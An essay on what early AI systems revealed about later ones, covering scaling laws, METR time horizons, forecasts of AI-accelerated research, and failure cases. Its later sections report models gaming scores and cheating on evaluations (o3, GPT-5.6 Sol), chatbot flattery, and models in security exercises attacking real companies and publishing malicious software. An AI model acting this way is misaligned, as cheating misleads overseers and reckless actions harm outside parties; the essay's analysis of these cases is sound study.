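The expert systems of the 1980s, programs made of rules written by hand to capture a specialist's knowledge, fail nearly all of these tests. They worked "only within extremely narrow domains", as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* puts it. People had to write new rules for each new field, and faster computers did not remove that work. Mitchell explains that the specialists also relied on common sense without realizing it, so they never wrote it down. A planner in 1985 who studied the best expert system would have learned almost nothing about what language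 models would do. The failures were more instructive than the successes because they suggested that machines would have to get everyday knowledge in some other way.

AlphaGo is a mixed case. The trained program could play only Go. The method behind it was more general, but it relied on clear rules, a definite winner and practically unlimited practice, which few tasks outside games offer. In 2021 Mitchell cited Gary Marcus's example of charades, a game that is easy for people but was then far beyond AI. Still, like many current language models, AlphaGo was a neural network trained partly through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them.

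GPT-2 did much better on these tests, although it was far less impressive to watch. OpenAI reported in 2019 that the model could translate, summarise and answer questions a little, without any training aimed at those tasks. The breadth of its abilities deserved attention, even though it did most of the tasks badly enough to justify being unimpressed by the quality of its work. OpenAI's successor model, GPT-3, had much the same design, with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that language models generally get dramatically better at producing language as developers increase their size and the amount of text they learn from.

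This is partly hindsight. In 2019, the evidence for the second condition came from a short series of models, and a careful observer might have put the chance of a model like GPT-3 at well under 50%. But people could check these conditions at the time, and the critics who called GPT-2 "nothing special" mostly didn't address them.

### A model trained on everything

Today's frontier models do well at many things, but Mitchell doubts that this breadth means what it would in a person, so it may not be enough to satisfy the first condition. She writes in The Yale Review that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, whereas AI is "jagged", excellent at some problems and surprisingly bad at others much like them. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small, all the models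 they tested did substantially worse. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

Practice is the main difficulty. In 2021, Mitchell pointed out that a program could master an Atari game and then have to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. When Quanta Magazine asked her this year whether machines still could not transfer their skills, she replied that language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer, especially in mathematics. In the table of invented numbers, we may be in the last row while believing we are in the fourth.

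New mathematics is the best evidence against this worry, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. AI recently solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell called this creative, but it also reminded her of a 1970s program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had tried. I think the proofs show that these models can go beyond their training data, but not that the same will happen in work where nobody can easily check the result, such as diplomacy or running a company.

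Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to add up such evidence. A comment in *Nature* this year argued that current models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its claim that no single test is definitive, "but evidence accumulates". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that benchmarks isolate narrow skills by design, so success on them is a limited guide to general intelligence. Failures are limited evidence too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer from a model's failure at some logic puzzles that it cannot reason at all, since people also differ in how well they reason.

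Part of this disagreement is about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes "realists", who think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have more or less of, from "pluralists", who think it is many capacities with no common scale. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask whether the ant is more intelligent than a bird that remembers where it hid thousands of seeds. When a larger model scores higher on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on those tests.

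Governments do not need to settle whether the pluralists are right. If they are, it is a mistake to infer from a model's hacking skill that AGI is near, but it may still be reasonable to infer that the next model will be better at hacking. Oldenburg and colleagues expect pluralists to look for separate dangers in separate areas, each with its own remedy. That would change what governments plan for, but they would still have reason to plan.

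### If advanced AI uses known methods

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for preparing for "prosaic AGI", a system that can do what people do, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. His main reason was that for thirty years, learning programs with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against programs whose designers tried to work out how thinking works.

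Christiano thought researchers could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, nearly as well before prosaic AGI existed as after. They would not know the details of the eventual design, but he argued that this would reduce their productivity only by a limited factor. If there were four equally likely designs, each needing completely different safety work, researchers who picked one would have a one in four chance of doing the right work, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. He also thought that work done now would matter most if AGI came soon, which is when it would most likely be prosaic.

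The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, started a project on a similar assumption. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that future AGI would share many qualities with the machine learning of the time. But Taylor (2016), in the agenda for this research, warned that a safety measure will probably stop working on a more capable system if it works only because the current one has not discovered some fact or cannot think of some strategy. So a safeguard's success on an early system is weaker evidence about later systems than it looks.

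Ten years later, Christiano's bet looks good so far. Frontier models are still neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, and they now solve famous problems in mathematics. He expected their abilities to come mostly from reinforcement learning, but much of their breadth comes from predicting text. He was still right about the family of methods, and his argument allowed for errors of detail like this one.

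### If it needs a new kind of system

Advanced AI may need an idea that nobody has had yet, in which case present systems would be poor evidence about it. Some leading researchers think today's approach has deep limits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", according to The Yale Review. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that current AI agents do not learn during a task as people do, and predicts that changing this would take "an architectural breakthrough rather than incremental scaling".

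LeCun and Browning's claim is hard to apply to current models, because developers no longer train them on language alone. The point about learning during a task is more serious, but a breakthrough there could add to today's models without changing most of how they work. The change from expert systems to neural networks was much more drastic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the two as rival schools, one using logic and the other statistics. A regulator who had planned around expert systems might have required companies to submit a program's rules for inspection, but a neural network has no list of rules to submit.

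A change like that would make present evidence less reliable, undercutting forecasts that advanced AI is close and, equally, any reassurance people draw from the weaknesses of current models. It would also matter more for some rules than for others. A limit on the computing power companies may use for training depends on powerful systems continuing to need a lot of it, while a requirement to test what a system can do before its release applies however the system works.

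Lessons about firms and states could still apply even if a completely different method replaced neural networks. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, other groups soon replicated it, which shows how little time one company can gain by acting alone when others know how to build the same system. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that a state can stop a product quickly.

Some of these patterns have already persisted through a change of method. Mitchell describes how early successes in the 1960s brought optimism and money, and critical official reports in Britain and the United States in 1973 led to sharp cuts. The same cycle recurred in the 1980s with expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both times, governments took early success as a promise of more and, when later results disappointed them, concluded that the research was worthless.

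Lessons about how AI developers behave apply to later systems only if the same kinds of organisations stay in charge. Companies that compete for customers have reasons to announce their models and let outsiders use them. If a military programme built the first advanced AI in secret, the behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic would be a poor guide to it, even if the system were developed directly from GPT-2.

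## What do trends across successive systems show?

Of the four similarities that can connect an early system to a later one, the one people can measure fairly precisely is how much AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power. Even a very weak system can help show this trend. GPT-2 could handle only computing tasks that take a skilled person about two seconds. GPT-3, released fifteen months later, could handle tasks of about nine seconds. Neither model was useful as a programmer, but the two figures together give a rate of growth that people can project into the future. Whether they should make that projection depends on what was measured and why the growth has continued.

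### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set of these laws for language models in January 2020. The best-known later version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

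L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69 and the constants A and B at about 406 and 411. Other researchers later fitted the same data and got somewhat different values.

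For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The gains shrink predictably as the loss approaches its floor of 1.69, so developers can estimate a large model's loss before training it. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described predicting that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

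The formula cannot be used to work out what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 cannot. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On one arithmetic test, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to about 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. If important abilities usually appeared like this, extrapolating from weak systems would not help governments much with the question that matters most to them, which is what stronger systems will be able to do.

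Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time succeeds on 3% of the questions. At 70% per digit it succeeds on 17%, at 90% on 59%, and at 98% on 90%. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. When partly correct answers earned credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

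People who measure partial progress finely enough can often see an ability coming. But for many purposes, only complete success counts. An exploit that almost works does not get an attacker into a network, so a smooth improvement in skill can still produce a sudden change in what people can do with a model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress in human working time, a more familiar unit than loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

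METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt them as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that one very slow person does not dominate. Where it has no reliable timings, mostly for the long tasks, it uses estimates. People had timed only five of the 31 long tasks.

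The model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The parameter k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and k equal to 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one.

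A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR uses times from people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do.

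### What two points could have predicted

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then the horizon after t days is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in days. METR's estimate of d depends on where the line begins. It is 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes when it came out in November 2025. Projected a year ahead, that becomes about 19 hours at the slowest of these rates, 37 hours at the middle one and 92 hours at the fastest.

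Suppose someone in 2020 had known only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The horizon grew from 2 seconds to 9, or 2.17 doublings, in 469 days, so they would have estimated d at about 216 days. The last column of the table projects that rate forward.

| Model | Released | Estimated 50% horizon | Projection from GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | (used for the projection) |
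| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | (used for the projection) |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1 minute 14 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2 hours |

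The projection is almost exactly right for GPT-4, but too low by a factor of about 3.4 for Opus 4.5 and six for Opus 4.6. Those errors are large, but the alternatives were worse. Someone who assumed that horizons would grow by the same number of seconds each year would have predicted 40 seconds for Opus 4.6, and someone who looked only at what GPT-3 could do would have had no prediction.

The close match for GPT-4 is partly luck. If GPT-2's true figure was anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and GPT-3's from 8.5 to 9.5 seconds, the same method gives anything from 27 minutes to 7 hours for Opus 4.5. Two points also cannot show whether growth is exponential. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2020, because METR did not publish its method until 2025. In 2020, Kaplan's scaling laws gave people a reason to expect the improvement to continue, but no way to express it in hours of work.

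Forecasters still guessed too low when they had more data points. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the new figure literally because its 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

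*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human timings, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. So METR's data are better evidence of how fast the horizons have grown than of how long any model's horizon is.

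In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian calculated that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably exaggerates the speed-up that METR measured from 2024 but cannot account for all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the range in February 2025, with a time horizon of one hour. The rise from there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later implies a doubling time of about 97 days, or 144 days with the lowest plausible figure for Opus 4.6. Both are shorter than the long-run average.

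### Is progress speeding up?

Measures other than METR's also show faster progress since 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show a speed-up. The exception is a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This suggests that progress sped up most where developers focused their training.

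In 2026 there was evidence of a further speed-up, this time with AI itself as the suspected cause. Anthropic let METR examine internal data on its research, including the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. Someone who sees only released models could miss this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single jump in capabilities, with Mythos, and otherwise the old pace of improvement, but that the internal models are not.

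Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was a little more cautious, writing in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubled pace of progress plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed that threshold.

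Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time, and in a simple economic model that weights the two equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on a slightly higher figure because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

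### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has used such measurements to forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in the spring, relied mainly on time horizons and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

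By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in extrapolating time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts most after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* attributes about 80% of METR's twofold speed-up to AI and calculates that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the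 best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all revised their forecasts in response to the same report, and neither they nor their readers could see the evidence behind it. They also wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In February, before the report on Anthropic, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, had put the near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032. Despite the earlier date, Kwa's result gives an idea of how much such forecasts depend on the model used. However, progress in 2026 was again faster than expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan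 Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI work, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Critics of these extrapolations object that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR agrees, and has published some of the best evidence for the objection. In March 2026, it found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests.

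METR has since tried to measure messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. The new tasks included longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But the models designed no new evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so one would expect models to be weak at tasks that need judgment.

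In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Naam estimates that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the start of September, Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with an extrapolation of 26.7 hours for the best models.

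Naam's post lists some replies: the benchmark index used for the conversion may be a poor one, Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and some of the tasks that staff hand to AI may be impossible. Another reply is that the gap matters less if both trends grow at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, from very different starting points. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by only about 22 months. Naam denies that the rates are equal, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, but four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether it will.

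Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

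The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is strong evidence that benchmarks miss something employers care about. The gap doesn't show that this quality is improving slowly, because the test covered only one organisation's work in one month. Epoch AI would have to repeat the test on later models to find out.

Reliability matters too, because small error rates add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes a twenty-step job only 54% of the time. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, so the trend already partly reflects this problem, though less so at high success rates. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%, and someone who cannot check a model's work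 would want a success rate well above 80%.

### Where the curve could bend

METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But exponential growth can't continue forever, and the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR acknowledges that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the eventual ceiling. The good fit so far therefore provides almost no evidence about when growth will stop.

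Anyone arguing that the trend will slow has to name something that will run out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the speed-up since 2024 came from developers quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning until it matched their spending on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They can catch up only once. If this was the whole cause, growth should return to its older rate, and the lasting effect would be to bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. METR's findings at Anthropic count against an early return to the old rate, but a new source of progress could hide for some time the fact that an old one has run out.

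Forecasts of distant dates depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would take about 7.4 doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours in November 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in autumn 2028 at 131 days, and in January 2030 at 196 days. Forecasts one or two doublings ahead are much more reliable, since there is less time for the rate to change.

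A government that needs five years to build a set of rules needs longer forecasts than these. At the slowest of the three rates, models' horizon would double about nine times in five years. Even if growth stopped halfway through, models would have a horizon of around 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work, on tasks that a computer can check.

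## Did the faults of early systems foreshadow those of later ones?

A government can use time horizons to estimate what later systems will be able to do, but to anticipate how they will go wrong, it has to look at how early systems fail. People who take early systems seriously often cite faults in toy systems that reappeared years later in products. Three such cases are documented well enough to check: programs that raise their score at the expense of the intended goal, people who grow attached to chatbots, and models that act recklessly because they misjudge what environment they are in.

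### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the lab trained with reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

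Nothing had malfunctioned, since going in circles scored better than finishing. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a "shaping reward", meaning points for steps on the way to a goal, and explains that such points can change which strategy is best. A stronger learner would only have circled more efficiently. This is reward hacking, and it is a small version of Norbert Wiener's fear about a machine that wins the war game on points.

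Researchers soon had long lists of similar cases. A robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table moved the table instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw, trained on human approval, that hovered in front of a ball so that its human judge thought it had grabbed the ball. The claw is the more worrying case because OpenAI had proposed human feedback as one of the remedies after the boat race.

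OpenAI also hoped that an agent could learn some common sense about what games are for by training on many of them. Today's language models have that kind of common sense, but they still cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted it. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the instructions.

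OpenAI's o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks. This may be because it could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic with Amodei and others, returned to the boat in an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He said it was no different from a language model trained to be helpful in conversation. He expects AI to go further than almost anyone thinks, and is "deeply afraid" because developers still can't quite get the behaviour they want. His proposals are milder than his language. He wants people to press AI companies for data on whatever worries them, such as jobs, children's mental health or misbehaving models.

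The comparison holds for the incentive, since in both cases developers reward something measurable that only roughly matches what they want. It is weaker for what goes on inside the system. METR points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what a race is, so it couldn't have known it was cheating. Clark's retelling also exaggerates the boat's purpose by describing it as willing to keep setting itself on fire for points, whereas in the 2016 account the fires were a side effect. Someone reasoning from the boat alone might well have expected reward hacking to fade once machines understood what people meant, but it didn't.

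By 2026, cheating was common enough to distort measurements. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model on the same test setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models said that their behaviour was wrong less than half the time.

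Some faults that carried over to later systems were merely odd. When OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, the reward model it used happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Later models trained on those answers, and several versions mentioned goblins excessively.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Among the studies Rogero reviews, one found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, another found the same except for Anthropic's, and a third found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. So people could have used the boat to predict what kind of fault later systems would have, but not how often it would occur.

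### From ELIZA to companion chatbots

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about their family. The program understood nothing, but Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human. In a book ten years later, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists thought programs like this could soon treat patients.

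ELIZA's technique was a dead end for AI, and a planner who judged it only as technology would have been right to ignore it. But Weizenbaum noticed that people will confide in a machine that offers very little in return. Because this is a fact about people, it does not go out of date when the technology changes.

Evidence from 2025 shows the same readiness on a far larger scale. In October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. When the company replaced its GPT-4o model in August, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

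It is harder to establish whether this attachment harms people. In a four-week trial of 981 people by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion.

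The court cases concern much worse outcomes. Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and the company denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Settlements and allegations don't prove what caused a death, but nobody had reason to bring such a case over ELIZA.

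One reason for the difference is that ELIZA had no memory of earlier sessions, and no company gained from longer ones. Another is that developers train modern chatbots partly on people's approval, and people like flattery. Clark summarises a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers, which found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer who rewards high ratings will therefore tend to get flattery, much as OpenAI's reward produced a boat that went in circles. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and explained that it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Weizenbaum could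 not have seen this part of the problem in ELIZA because he wrote its replies by hand.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When another user asked where to see the new *Avatar* film, Sydney insisted that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022, and its replies became hostile when the user corrected it. Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and limited chats to five turns.

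The models in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 could take actions, whereas Sydney could only type. All four incidents happened during security exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was installed on 15 outside systems. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into other organisations' systems.

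Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026 before the company had found a fourth, judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe what they were told. In September, after more analysis, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm for the sake of the task.

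The case against Mythos 5 rests on several experiments. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model what the original had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Anthropic then replayed a moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the internet might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead with publishing about as often as before. It stopped choosing to publish only when told outright that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

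Mythos 5's faults resembled Sydney's in two ways. First, both models seem to have relied on a picture of the world that ended with their training data. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the computers as one sign that its surroundings were staged. Second, both did worse as the session went on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

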